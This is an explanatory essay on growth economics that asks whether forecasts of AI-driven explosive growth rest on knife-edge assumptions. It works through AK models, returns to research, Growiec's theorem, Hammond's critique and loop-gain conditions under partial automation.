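# Are forecasts of AI-driven explosive growth an artefact of knife-edge model assumptions?

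## The dispute and the growth theory behind it

In the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), explosive growth means that gross world product, the world economy's yearly output, grows by more than 30% a year. A 30% rate is about ten times the recent one. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth but in a little over two and a half years at 30%, and a decade of 30% growth multiplies it by almost fourteen.

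Some economists and forecasters think that AI able to replace human labour could bring explosive growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, bases much of the case on very long-run history. In the data it uses, world economic growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson explains the rise by a feedback loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. He argues that AI workers could take the place of the extra people and restart the loop.

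Like Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call explosive growth plausible but not certain in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. Their definition is slightly stricter. It requires output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a disaster does not count. They argue that standard growth models generally produce explosive growth once AI can substitute for people across most or all tasks, and they consider nine counterarguments, including regulation and scarce land and energy.

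In November 2023 Samuel Hammond answered both works in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth*, an essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation. He found them useful as thought experiments but objected to their method. He read both as relying on the AK model, in which output is proportional to capital, and said economists know that model for results that change completely when one parameter changes slightly. He called explosive growth "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". Hammond does expect AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time, and he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. In the paper he was answering, Erdil and Besiroglu had denied that their result needs the exact AK case.

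### Inputs, output and returns

Both sides argue with production functions. A production function is a formula for how much output an economy makes from given inputs. The usual textbook form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is roughly the percentage by which Y rises when K rises by 1%. In a competitive economy, α also equals capital's share of income. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theoretical literature, uses a figure of 33% for this share.

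If α is one-third, doubling capital while labour and technology stay the same raises output by only 26%. Doubling output with capital alone would require eight times as much capital. Economists call this diminishing returns, and Davidson illustrates it with laptops. The first extra laptops make workers more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use another one. Diminishing returns also explain why investment alone cannot sustain growth in this model. Machines wear out in proportion to their number, while each new machine adds less output than the one before, so at some point all investment goes into replacing old machines and the capital stock stops growing.

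If capital and labour both double, output doubles too, because the exponents one-third and two-thirds add up to one. Economists call this constant returns to scale. They justify it with the replication argument, which is that an economy could double its output by building a copy of every factory and staffing each copy with the same kinds of workers.

The copied factories can use the same inventions as the originals. Davidson takes this point from the economist Paul Romer, who described ideas as non-rival, meaning that many people can use one idea at once. Two factories can use the same solar-panel design at the same time, whereas a machine or a worker can only be in one place. So doubling capital and labour doubles output, and any improvement in technology raises it further. If A doubles along with K and L, output rises fourfold. An economy has increasing returns when doubling every input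 more than doubles output.

### Which inputs can accumulate

Increasing returns speed up growth only if output feeds back into the inputs. Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is a clear example, because more output means more investment, which adds to the capital stock. Growth models usually assume that people invest a fraction s of output Y and that a fraction δ of the capital stock K wears out each year, so the stock changes by sY − δK.

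Labour was once accumulable too. When food was scarce, a richer harvest allowed more children to survive, and the population grew with output. That link broke in the developed countries around 1880, when birth rates fell while incomes kept rising (the demographic transition). Since then extra output has made people richer and better educated but not more numerous. Davidson thinks this explains why growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating and has stayed near 2% per person a year for over a century. He concedes that other explanations are possible, such as more sharply diminishing returns to research in the twentieth century.

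Technology accumulates less directly, because output pays for researchers and their equipment, and the researchers then produce ideas. Ideas appear to get harder to find, so a steady rate of progress needs ever more research effort. In models with this feature, called semi-endogenous growth models, income per person can grow at a constant rate only while the number of researchers keeps growing. As human population growth slows, growth in income per person eventually slows too.

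AI that could do any human job would let the economy accumulate labour again. Erdil and Besiroglu model this with almost the same equation as for capital. The number of AI workers added each year is the part of savings spent on them divided by the cost of one AI system that does a human worker's job, minus the systems that wear out. The equation doesn't depend on birth rates. The supply of labour then rises as output grows or computing gets cheaper.

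The returns to accumulable inputs, d, are the percentage by which output rises when all accumulable physical inputs rise by 1% and technology stays fixed. While people do the work, capital is the only such input and d is about one-third. Once machines can do the work, labour's two-thirds also counts, and d rises to about one. Investment can then buy AI workers as well as capital, so the production function simplifies to Y = A × K, with K now covering both. This is the AK model, which is what Hammond means when he says that the labour term drops out.

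Land and natural resources are hard to accumulate, which pushes d below one. Technology pushes the other way because research also uses accumulable inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore argue that the economy can have increasing returns even if d is below one, provided the returns to research do not diminish too fast.

### Exponential, slower and faster growth

The long-run shape of growth depends on how these feedbacks add up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation that economists typically use for such loops. He applies it to the capability of AI systems, but it works in the same way for output. The yearly increase in output is proportional to output raised to some power m:

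dY/dt = k × Y^m

Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, k × Y^(m−1). If m is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. The growth rate falls as the economy gets larger if m is below 1, and rises if m is above 1. In a simple case, the production function is Y = K^d, a fixed share of output goes into new capital, and capital doesn't wear out. Then m equals 2 − 1/d, so m is above 1 exactly when d is.

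The table shows three economies that all start with output of 100 and growth of 3% a year. The figures in brackets are the growth rates at each point in time.

| Year | Sub-exponential (m = 0.5) | Exponential (m = 1) | Super-exponential (m = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (3.0%) | 100 (3.0%) | 100 (3.0%) |
| 20 | 169 (2.3%) | 182 (3.0%) | 204 (4.3%) |
| 40 | 256 (1.9%) | 332 (3.0%) | 625 (7.5%) |
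| 60 | 361 (1.6%) | 605 (3.0%) | 10,000 (30.0%) |

The three economies might be hard to tell apart for the first twenty years. By year 60 the super-exponential economy is more than sixteen times as large as the exponential one, and before year 67 its output becomes infinite in the equation. Mathematicians call this kind of path hyperbolic.

Critics sometimes object that the models predict infinite output, which is absurd. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The usual defence, which Davidson also gives, is that every growth model applies only within limits, and a curve can accurately describe decades of growth before some physical limit takes over. Ord adds that growth can be super-exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. This happens, for example, if the yearly increase is proportional to Y × log(Y) instead of a power of Y, or if each trip around the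 feedback loop takes some minimum time, such as the time needed to build factories or train new AI systems.

Whether growth accelerates does not settle whether it becomes explosive within a given period. In the table, growth that accelerates from the first day still takes almost sixty years to reach 30%. Growth can also be explosive without accelerating. Trammell and Korinek consider a fully automated economy in which land is fixed and earns 5% of income. Growth there is exponential and never accelerates, because fixed land limits the feedback. Yet in the long run output grows 20 times as fast as technology, compared with about 1.5 times when capital's share is 33% and the workforce is constant. Technology growth of 1.5% a year would be enough for output growth of 30%.

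This distinction is easy to miss because the literature uses "explosive" in two senses. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for super-exponential growth of any speed, while Davidson's earlier report and Erdil and Besiroglu use it for growth above 30%.

### Three charges behind the word "knife-edge"

In growth economics, a knife-edge condition requires a parameter to equal one exact value, and the smallest departure from that value changes the long-run result. The term has a longer history as a criticism of the opposite forecast, that growth will stay exponential. Davidson points out that theorists have struggled for decades to explain why it should, since most of their models need some parameter to take exactly the right value and give no reason why it would. The middle column of the table has this problem. In the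 debate about AI, "knife-edge" now covers at least three complaints, and different evidence bears on each.

One charge is that explosive growth needs a single exact parameter value. This exact-value charge is mathematical, and anyone can check it by seeing whether the model's condition is an equality or an inequality. In the equation above, acceleration requires m to be greater than 1, which many values satisfy. Ord still gives a reason for some care. An exponent of exactly 1 looks vanishingly unlikely only to someone who has already assumed that growth follows a power of Y and that the power could be anything. Under other formulas, the same kind of growth can be ordinary.

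A result that holds over a wide range of values can still be fragile if it flips at a threshold and nobody knows which side the world is on. This objection applies to most of the recent work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for instance, gives a condition for AI research to speed itself up without outside help. The return to research, multiplied by the response of research effort to better AI and by the response of AI capabilities to better algorithms, must exceed 1. Any value above 1 will do, but if credible estimates ran from 0.7 to 1.5, the model would settle very little by itself. Hammond raises this kind of objection when he doubts that past estimates of the return to research would stay stable with a vast number of AI researchers. Answering him requires measurement and some idea of how different the next few decades would look just below and just above the threshold.

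The remaining complaint is that the conclusion is already in the premises. Hammond compares the models to the old joke about an economist stranded with tinned food who assumes a can-opener. If a forecaster assumes that investment can multiply workers without limit, rapid growth follows with little further argument. The complaint is harder to assess than it looks, because the premises of every valid deduction in some sense contain its conclusion. It has force when a premise is as doubtful as the conclusion, or when it brings in something that its defenders have not argued for. Full automation is such a premise. It requires AI and machines to do every task that people now do in production and research, and to do it cheaply. Assessing it requires evidence about which tasks AI can take over and how much the tasks left to people would hold back the rest. Better estimates of the returns to research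 would not help with this.

Hammond's phrase "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics" combines two charges that are hard to reconcile, that explosive growth requires an exact parameter value and that it follows trivially from the premise of full automation. If explosive growth follows from full automation under almost any parameter values, it may be trivial, but it is not fragile. The result is far from trivial if it requires one exact value, because full automation would then produce explosive growth only with a further and very unlikely coincidence.

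## What is fragile in the AK model

The AK model is the borderline case of a simple equation for investment. Let K stand for everything that investment can build up, and let output be B × K^α, where the constant B covers technology and any fixed inputs. Here α is Hammond's symbol for the returns to accumulable inputs, d. If people invest a fraction s of output and nothing wears out, the stock changes by

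dK/dt = s × B × K^α

Dividing by K gives a growth rate of s × B × K^(α−1). As the stock gets larger, this rate falls if α is below 1, stays the same if α equals 1 and rises if α is above 1. Integrating the equation gives the whole path. With K₀ for the starting stock and g₀ for its starting growth rate, the solution for any α other than 1 is

K(t) = K₀ × [1 + (1 − α) × g₀ × t]^(1/(1−α))

and the growth rate at time t is g₀ divided by the expression in square brackets.

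Suppose α is one-third and growth starts at 3% a year. The bracket reaches 2 after 50 years, so growth has halved to 1.5%, and the next halving takes another century. The growth rate falls towards zero, but the stock still rises without limit. Growiec (2010) notes in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* that economists sometimes wrongly assume a variable must settle at a finite level if its growth rate falls to zero.

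If α is exactly 1, the growth rate is s × B for ever. This is the AK model.

If α is four-thirds, the bracket shrinks instead of growing. Growth that starts at 3% a year reaches 30% in year 90, and in year 100 the bracket hits zero and the stock becomes infinite in the equation. In general, this happens after 1/((α − 1) × g₀) years. It happens for every α above 1, but later the closer α is to 1.

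The contrast is sharper if a fraction δ of the stock wears out each year. Growth then eventually stops when α is below 1, but stays constant at s × B − δ in the AK model, where α equals 1. When α is above 1, the stock grows ever faster if it starts out large enough and shrinks toward zero if it starts out smaller.

### Hammond's argument and the models he criticises

Hammond's knife-edge charge in his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation rests on the same three cases. He argues that once AI has removed labour from the formula, everything depends on whether α is below, at or above 1. He knows that Davidson, and Erdil and Besiroglu, argue for increasing returns to accumulable inputs rather than simply setting α to 1, but he thinks they need "mammoth assumptions" to reach that conclusion.

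His mathematics is right, but it does not describe Erdil and Besiroglu's main model. In that model Erdil and Besiroglu write output as A × K^d, and A is not a constant. Research spending I raises it:

(1/A) × dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

The parameter φ measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances, and λ measures how much progress responds to extra spending. The returns to research, r, equal λ/φ. Output growth equals the growth of technology, A, plus d times the growth of capital, K. If A were constant and d were 0.9, growth would fade as in the one-third example, only more slowly. Research can outweigh this slowdown, and growth accelerates whenever r + d is greater than 1, which does not require any parameter to take an exact value.

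Technology and growth are tightly coupled in the equations of the AK model, because only improving technology can stop growth from fading when d is below 1. Hammond writes instead that technology becomes irrelevant in this model and that the two are in some sense "completely decoupled". He has a better objection to the value of r, which he expects to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough, but the fragility of the AK model is not evidence for or against that.

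Erdil and Besiroglu do use a true AK structure in a simpler model with fixed technology. Output depends on workers with an exponent of 0.7 and on capital with an exponent of 0.3. In the long run, AI workers, capital and output all grow at the same constant rate, which depends on the saving rate and the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu take the remaining numbers from the 2019 US economy. They put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, based on hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. With a saving rate of 20%, growth is then almost exactly 30% a year.

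Growth in this model is explosive but does not accelerate. The growth rate would decline if d were slightly below 1, but so slowly that over a few decades the exact value of d matters less than the other numbers. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, doubling the cost of an AI worker to $30,000 lowers growth to about 18%. They also assume that equipment wears out at far less than 30% a year. If AI hardware lasts about five years, so that a fifth of it wears out annually, the growth rate in the formula falls by 14 percentage points. They find that an investment delay of a few years could cut growth to about 60% of its previous rate. They consider this effect small compared with their uncertainty about costs and saving, but it would reduce growth of 30% to less than 20%.

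Hammond's charge fits one of Davidson's many models, which he adapts from the economist William Nordhaus, though Davidson criticises the AK model himself. In that model, machines can easily replace workers, so output approaches A × K (technology times capital), and technology improves at a steady rate that the modeller chooses. Capital grows at s × A − δ, where s is the saving rate and δ is depreciation, so every improvement in A raises the growth rate, and growth accelerates without limit. This acceleration requires exactly constant returns to capital. If land is a fixed input with an exponent of 0.1, growth under full automation settles at nine times the growth rate of technology. Hammond is therefore right that acceleration is fragile in this model, but very fast growth doesn't depend on exactly constant returns.

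### The linearity critique

Economists first aimed the complaint about exact values at models of steady growth. Models that try to explain growth, instead of assuming that technology improves by itself, rely on some equation of the form

dX/dt = k × X^m

Constant growth requires m to equal 1. The equation is then linear in X, so economists call the objection to this assumption the linearity critique. Charles Jones developed it in papers published in 1999 and 2005. Growiec lists the variables theorists have used for X. Physical capital gives the AK model. Human capital, meaning people's knowledge and skills, gives a model associated with Hirofumi Uzawa and Robert Lucas. Technology gives research-based models such as Paul Romer's, and population gives semi-endogenous models. In each case, the theorist has to explain why m should be exactly 1.

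Davidson illustrates the difficulty with Frankel's 1962 version of the AK model. Output is K^(1/3) × (E × L)^(2/3), where K is capital, L is the number of workers, E is the productivity of each worker, and the exponents are illustrative. Productivity rises with capital per worker according to E = (K/L)^q. Substituting this into the output formula gives capital a total exponent of 1/3 + 2q/3, which equals 1 only if q = 1. Frankel assumed q = 1, which means that doubling capital per worker exactly doubles productivity.

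Davidson asks why doubling capital should exactly double output, rather than raise it by a factor of 1.9 or 2.1. More capital gives each worker more machinery, and it also leads firms to discover better methods that other firms copy. He sees no reason why two such different effects should combine to give exactly 1. Frankel's assumption also has a strange implication. When q is 1, the number of workers cancels out of the formula, so hiring more people adds nothing to output. Robert Solow, whose own model had made technology exogenous, called this kind of theory "very unrobust" in 1994. Davidson quotes Solow's remark that one "would have to believe in the tooth fairy" to expect exactly constant returns to capital.

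Research-based models have a similar problem. In Romer's model, a given number of researchers must raise technology by the same percentage each year, however advanced it already is. Past discoveries give researchers better tools but also use up the easier ideas, and the model needs these two effects to cancel out exactly. Davidson compares this to breaking one tennis player's arm and the other's leg and expecting an even match. Some later models also need the number of product lines to grow exactly in proportion to the population, so they depend on two exact values.

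Past data cannot show that the exponent is exactly 1 because, as Growiec points out, no statistical test on real data will ever reject a sufficiently small departure from 1. In the investment equation without wear, growth that starts at 2% would still be 1.96% after a century if the exponent α were 0.99. A hundred years of steady growth is therefore good evidence that the exponent was close to 1 or that some other process kept growth steady, but very weak evidence that growth will stay constant for ever.

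### Growiec's theorem

Well-designed models have this problem too. Christiaans (2004) proved for a restricted class of models that constant exponential growth always requires a knife-edge condition. Growiec's *Beyond the Linearity Critique* (2007) generalised the proof to a wide class of growth models.

Growiec defines a knife-edge condition as one satisfied only by a set of parameter values with an empty interior. This means that arbitrarily close to every value that satisfies the condition, there are others that violate it. A single point on a line is such a set, and so is a line drawn across a sheet of paper.

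Growiec's 2010 paper proves that any model whose solution follows the required path exactly has other models arbitrarily close to it that do not produce that path. He adds a tiny constant to one of the model's equations and shows that, however small the constant is, the old path no longer solves them.

The argument also applies to growth that is not exponential. Growiec shows that any smooth growth pattern the modeller fixes in advance needs a knife-edge condition, so allowing a more general pattern replaces one exact requirement with another. This holds for arithmetic growth, in which a quantity rises by the same amount every year, and for the S-shaped logistic curve.

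The theorem therefore also applies to explosive growth if a forecaster claims that output will follow one particular curve, but not if the claim is only that growth will accelerate. The table compares the two claims for the investment equation without wear.

| Claim about the stock K | Values of α that produce it |
|---|---|
| It rises by the same amount every year | exactly 0 |
| Its growth rate falls over time | any value below 1 |
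| Its growth rate stays constant | exactly 1 |
| Its growth rate rises over time | any value above 1 |
| It is proportional to 1/(T − t)², where T is the date at which it becomes infinite | exactly 1.5 |

The ranges in the table hold only within this family of equations. Growiec also proves that adding a tiny term to any model with unlimited growth can stop that growth or make it reach infinity at a finite date. An extra term can stop accelerating growth too. For example, if ε × K² is subtracted from the equation with α equal to 1.5, where ε is a very small number, the stock can never grow beyond (s × B/ε)². This ceiling is enormous when ε is tiny, so growth can accelerate for a long time before the ceiling matters. Such terms are a good reason to distrust predictions about the infinite future, but they count against a forecast for this century only if there is evidence that they are already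 large enough to matter.

### Davidson's reply and its limits

Davidson applies the critique to the forecast that growth will remain at about 2% per person. If knife-edge conditions make a forecast suspect, steady growth should be the most suspect, because it needs a parameter to have an exact value while fading and accelerating growth do not. He takes the difficulty of explaining steady growth as a sign that the last century may have been a transition. He expects growth to slow without major progress in AI. He still gives a probability of 20% to 25% that growth of about 2% will continue until 2100, partly because a mechanism economists have not identified could be keeping it steady.

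The same point arises outside the debate about AI. *Bubble Economics* (2023), a paper on asset prices, suggests that economists have overlooked how special steady growth is because they are trained to build models with a steady state. Uzawa's 1961 theorem implies that growth is balanced only if technology makes labour more productive and leaves the productivity of capital unchanged. Even slight progress in the productivity of capital breaks the balance, unless the production function is Cobb-Douglas. That function is also a knife-edge case, because it assumes an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of exactly 1.

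Davidson's reply answers the charge that acceleration needs an exact value of α, but it gives no reason to expect acceleration rather than slowing growth, since each occurs over a range of values. Suppose a forecaster thinks α is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2. The probability of acceleration is then 50%. If the range is 0.7 to 1.1 instead, the probability falls to 25%. Neither forecast relies on an exact value, but shifting the range by 0.1, which would be hard to detect in data, halves the probability.

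The reply also has less force where something holds a parameter at its exact value. Davidson accepts that not all knife-edge conditions are problematic. In a model by Oded Galor and David Weil, growth stays steady because faster growth leads people to have fewer children, which slows growth again, while slower growth has the opposite effect. Pietro Peretto claimed in 2020 to have built a model in which market incentives keep growth steady without any knife-edge condition, though Davidson suspects that it contains a hidden one.

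Davidson also thinks the replication argument can justify exactly constant returns, which is important for the AK model. In Frankel's economy, investment cannot produce more people, so constant returns to capital alone would be a coincidence. In a fully automated economy, investment can copy the workers along with the factories, so d is exactly 1 if land and resources are not scarce. Once AI can do all the work, Solow's joke about the tooth fairy is therefore a much weaker objection to the AK model, and the scarcity of land and resources is a more substantial one.

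### The special assumption in semi-endogenous models

Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that semi-endogenous models, or similar ones, explain the recent period of steady growth. These models avoid the exact value that Romer needed for technology, but they produce constant growth only under a special assumption, that the number of researchers grows exponentially. In the long run this requires exponential population growth. As Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) put it, growth "hinges entirely on population growth", since it is hard to think of another input that can keep growing but that people cannot produce.

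Jones defended the assumption as a biological fact, because people reproduce in proportion to their number. Solow replied in 2003 (quoted by Growiec) that birth rates probably depend on population size and that fertility in rich societies is a social phenomenon. Growiec adds that logistic curves best describe isolated animal populations, and wonders whether people are so different.

Davidson considers the assumption reasonable for the past, when population did grow roughly exponentially, but not for this century, in which the United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably. Even in the past, population growth explains only part of economic growth, according to a study he cites by John Fernald and Jones. It attributes 58% of growth since 1950 to the rising share of people in research and another 20% to better education, neither of which can rise for ever. If the study is right,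 several temporary changes happened to add up to a nearly constant growth rate.

The models also assume that ideas get harder to find at a constant rate. Davidson sees this as a milder problem, because that rate could change within a wide range without making growth fall to zero or become infinite.

Progress can continue in the models even if population stops growing. In *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Groth uses Jones's 1995 model with zero population growth to argue that economists need a broader concept than exponential growth. His alternative, regular growth, ranges from arithmetic to exponential growth and includes paths on which the growth rate keeps falling while the level rises without limit.

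The prediction of explosive growth does not require exponential population growth, because the number of AI workers does not depend on birth rates. But the assumption does affect the evidence for the prediction. Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, trusts semi-endogenous models partly because they fit past growth well. If that fit depends on a special pattern of population growth, or on temporary changes that happened to offset one another, past growth is weaker evidence for the research equation they apply to an automated economy.

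### Hammond's own forecast

Hammond expects the temporary speed-up to come from a series of S-shaped surges as AI spreads through the economy. The economy would then reach a steady state "at a higher balanced growth rate". Elsewhere he argues that technology grows by addition, not multiplication. Income per person then rises by a similar amount each year, so its growth rate trends to zero.

These are two different endings. Balanced growth normally means growth at a constant percentage rate, which requires a knife-edge condition according to Growiec's theorem. Hammond relies on neoclassical models, in which technology improves for reasons outside the model. These can produce constant growth because the modeller assumes a constant rate of technological progress, so they still depend on an exact value, but as an assumption. If he instead means that income rises by exactly the same amount each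 year, that is also a knife-edge case, as the first row of the table shows.

There is some empirical support for additive growth. Hammond cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who studies total factor productivity, the part of output that the measured quantities of capital and labour do not explain. Philippon finds that trend growth rates estimated from exponential models are unstable, whereas the yearly additions to US productivity changed their trend only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. He also finds two breaks in the trend of British income per person from 1600 to 1914, one between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830. Hammond expects AI to cause the next break.

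The additive view strongly limits growth. Suppose technology stands at 100 and rises by 2 a year. If AI makes the yearly addition five times as large, technology growth jumps from 2% to 10%, but it falls to 5% after ten years and is back at 2% after forty. Growth of 30% would require an addition fifteen times the original, and with that same addition growth would fall to 23% a year later. If output grew at the same rate as technology, sustained growth of 30% would be impossible.

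However, output need not grow at that rate if AI makes labour accumulable. In an AK economy, capital grows at s × A − δ. If A rises by a constant amount each year, so does this growth rate, and output accelerates even though technology grows only additively. With d below 1, growth eventually fades, but in the long run output still grows 1/(1 − d) times as fast as technology. To get his forecast from additive technology, Hammond must therefore also assume that returns to accumulable inputs are well below 1, or that AI will remain unable to do some important tasks.

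Hammond argues that AI workers would bring diminishing returns, citing Qatar, where employers can draw on an almost unlimited supply of migrants, so one more worker adds very little. Any standard production function implies this when labour grows much faster than everything else. In Erdil and Besiroglu's models, however, capital grows along with the AI workforce, and in their main model technology does too. Qatar would be a closer comparison if its machines, buildings and know-how had grown as fast as its workforce, and output per worker had still fallen.

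Hammond's forecast makes at least as many assumptions as the one he criticises. It depends on additive technological progress, returns to research that fall towards zero, and some limit on how far AI workers and machines can expand output together. His broader claim, that growth will surge and then slow down, does not require any parameter to take an exact value. In Erdil and Besiroglu's main model, growth eventually slows whenever r + d is below 1, so Hammond could be right about the outcome even though their forecast is not the knife-edge result he describes.

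## When accumulable inputs have increasing returns

The case for accelerating growth starts with the replication argument that duplicating an entire economy, including every factory and worker, doubles its output. Output could more than double, because the owners could improve on an exact copy, for instance by having each factory specialise in half of the products. If AI could do every job, investment could pay for everything in the copy except land and natural resources, and d would be close to 1.

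The original and the copy can use the same ideas, so better technology raises output further and gives increasing returns. How much this speeds up growth depends on r, the returns to research.

### Deriving the condition

In Erdil and Besiroglu's main model, Y = A × K^d, fixed shares of output go into new capital and into research, and nothing wears out. Writing g for growth rates,

g_Y = g_A + d × g_K

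Suppose output grows at a constant rate g. Capital must then also grow at g, because new capital is a fixed share of output, and so must research spending. In the idea equation, (1/A) × dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ, technology grows steadily only if the extra spending exactly makes up for the greater difficulty of new ideas. This requires φ × g_A = λ × g, so technology grows at (λ/φ) × g, or r × g. Substituting both results into the first equation gives

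g = (r + d) × g

Constant growth above zero is therefore possible only if r + d is exactly 1. If d is 1 and r is 0.32, output growth of 3% leads to enough additional capital and research to raise output by 3.96%, so growth accelerates. On a chart of r against d, the combinations that give steady growth form a single line, with accelerating growth everywhere above it.

Erdil and Besiroglu prove the acceleration more rigorously in an appendix. They write the growth rate as the sum of a research term, proportional to A^(−φ) × Y^λ, and a capital term, proportional to A^(1/d) × Y^(1−1/d). Better technology shrinks the research term and enlarges the capital term. By a standard inequality, the sum is at least as large as a weighted product of the two terms, and with the right weights A cancels out. This leaves a lower limit that depends only on output:

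growth rate ≥ c × Y^((r + d − 1)/(1/φ + d))

Here c is a positive constant. The exponent is positive whenever r + d is above 1, so the growth rate rises with output, and in the equation output becomes infinite at a finite date. But the exponent can be small. With d = 1, r = 0.32 and λ = 1, it is about 0.24, so output has to grow about 17-fold for the growth rate to double.

Erdil and Besiroglu take r = 0.32 from an estimate for the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With that value, d can fall as low as 0.68 before acceleration stops. At 0.68, doubling every machine, building and AI worker would raise output by only 60%. d would be that low only if land and other fixed inputs had an exponent of almost one-third.

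The same estimate implies that growth does not accelerate while people do the work, because with d at one-third, r would have to exceed two-thirds. This fits Davidson's explanation that growth stopped accelerating because of the demographic transition. He finds that various models would have predicted continued acceleration in the twentieth century, despite the steeply diminishing returns to research, if population had kept rising with output.

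Increasing returns can also come from investment. In a 1962 model by Kenneth Arrow, investment makes workers more productive because firms learn by using new equipment. If labour productivity is proportional to K^q, where K is capital and q is below 1, growth in income per person depends on population growth. Davidson shows that if capital can also do the work of labour, the exponent on capital becomes 1 + q × (1 − α), where α is capital's original exponent. This is above 1 for any positive q. If α is one-third and q is 0.3, the exponent is 1.2, and doubling capital multiplies output by about 2.3.

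Not every growth model has the research model's margin between 0.68 and 1. Davidson also considers Lucas's model, in which people's skills drive growth, and replaces human labour with AI. Growth accelerates if capital and labour have exactly constant returns. If a fixed input makes those returns slightly diminishing, the growth rate instead rises once and then stays constant.

### When ideas and capital are complements

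Erdil and Besiroglu first attempt a more general proof, but it does not work with their own estimate of r, 0.32. They treat ideas as one input among many and make no assumption about how the inputs combine. If physical inputs have constant returns and ideas also have an exponent of 1, total returns are 2. They assume all inputs grow in proportion, so the input that is hardest to increase limits the growth rate. The proof then guarantees accelerating growth only if 2 × r is greater than 1, which requires r to be above 0.5.

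The requirement is exact when the inputs are perfect complements, so that more of one is useless without more of the others. Suppose output is the square of whichever is smaller, technology or capital. Doubling both then quadruples output, but doubling capital alone adds nothing. Output growth of 1% leads to technology growth of 0.32%, which raises output by only 0.64%, so growth fades. If output is instead technology times capital (A × K), more capital raises output even without better technology. Output growth of 1% then leads to 1% more capital and 0.32% better technology, which together raise output by 1.32%.

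Erdil and Besiroglu get the weaker condition r + d > 1 by assuming, as Bloom and colleagues do, that ideas multiply the output of all other inputs. The replication argument supports this assumption. A second factory built from existing designs doubles output without any new idea, which could not happen if ideas and capital were perfect complements. More generally, if doubling all physical inputs doubles output at every level of technology, output must equal the quantity of those inputs times a factor that depends on technology and on the mix of inputs.

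This defence is weaker if some scarce physical input can't be copied, because new machines may be of little use until researchers find a way to use less of that input. In that case the economy could behave more like the example with perfect complements, and r = 0.32 might not be enough.

### Partial automation and the loop gain

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that growth can accelerate in their model even if people still do some of the work. They assume that machines do a share of the tasks in production and a share of the tasks in research. Let these shares be a and b. With a constant number of people and an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, the two equations are

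Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

(1/A) × dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) × K^(b×λ)

Capital and ideas reinforce each other. Suppose technology improves by 1%. Output and investment rise, and capital grows until diminishing returns stop it, by which point it is 1/(1 − a) percent larger. Each extra 1% of capital then raises technology by b × r percent, because machines do part of the research. Multiplying the two effects gives the loop gain:

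γ = b × r / (1 − a)

If γ is 0.75, the first 1% improvement leads to a second of 0.75%, a third of 0.56% and so on. These add up to about 4%, so the feedback magnifies the original improvement but eventually dies away. If γ is above 1, each round is larger than the one before and growth accelerates without limit.

This is the condition r + d > 1 in another form. With partial automation, the returns to accumulable inputs are a and the effective returns to research are b × r. Their sum exceeds 1 exactly when b × r > 1 − a, which is the same as γ > 1.

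The 2019 paper had the right condition but a flawed proof. The economist Philip Trammell noticed the error and supplied a correct proof, which also appears in his review with Anton Korinek. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) recalls suspecting that there must be a cleaner proof. He gave the problem to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025 and published its answer in January, commenting that he wished he had come up with it himself in 2017.

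The new proof replaces K with K^(1−a) and A with A^φ. This removes the diminishing returns from each equation, so each new variable increases at a rate proportional to a power of the other. The two powers multiply to γ. When γ is above 1, the technology variable increases at a rate of at least a constant times some power of itself above 1, so it becomes infinite at a finite date. The main steps leave out wear and tear on capital. A remark in the proof gives an argument, without the full working, that wear cannot prevent this outcome because investment eventually outgrows it.

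Suppose machines do the same share x of tasks in production and research, and r is 0.32. The loop gain is then

γ = 0.32 × x / (1 − x)

This passes 1 when x reaches 1/1.32, or about 76%. The table shows the loop gain for several values of x. The last column adds the assumption, not in Jones's version, that the human workforce grows by 1% a year. As long as γ is below 1, long-run growth is then (1 + r)/(1 − γ) times the growth of the workforce.

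| Share of tasks done by machines | Loop gain γ | Long-run output growth with 1% workforce growth |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.16 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 0.32 | 1.9% |
| 60% | 0.48 | 2.5% |
| 70% | 0.75 | 5.2% |
| 75% | 0.96 | 33% |
| 80% | 1.28 | accelerates |
| 90% | 2.88 | accelerates |

Growth is already explosive when x is 75%, although it does not accelerate in the long run, so the 76% threshold does not separate slow growth from explosive growth. But long-run growth is very sensitive to x just below the threshold, rising from 5% to 33% as x goes from 70% to 75%. An economy that close to the threshold would also take a long time to approach its long-run growth rate.

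Machines' shares of production and research need not be equal. If machines did all the research, they would need to do only 68% of production. If they did 90% of production, 31% of research would be enough. Automating research alone is not enough in this model. With machines doing a third of production, as in the first row of the table, fully automating research raises the loop gain to only 0.48.

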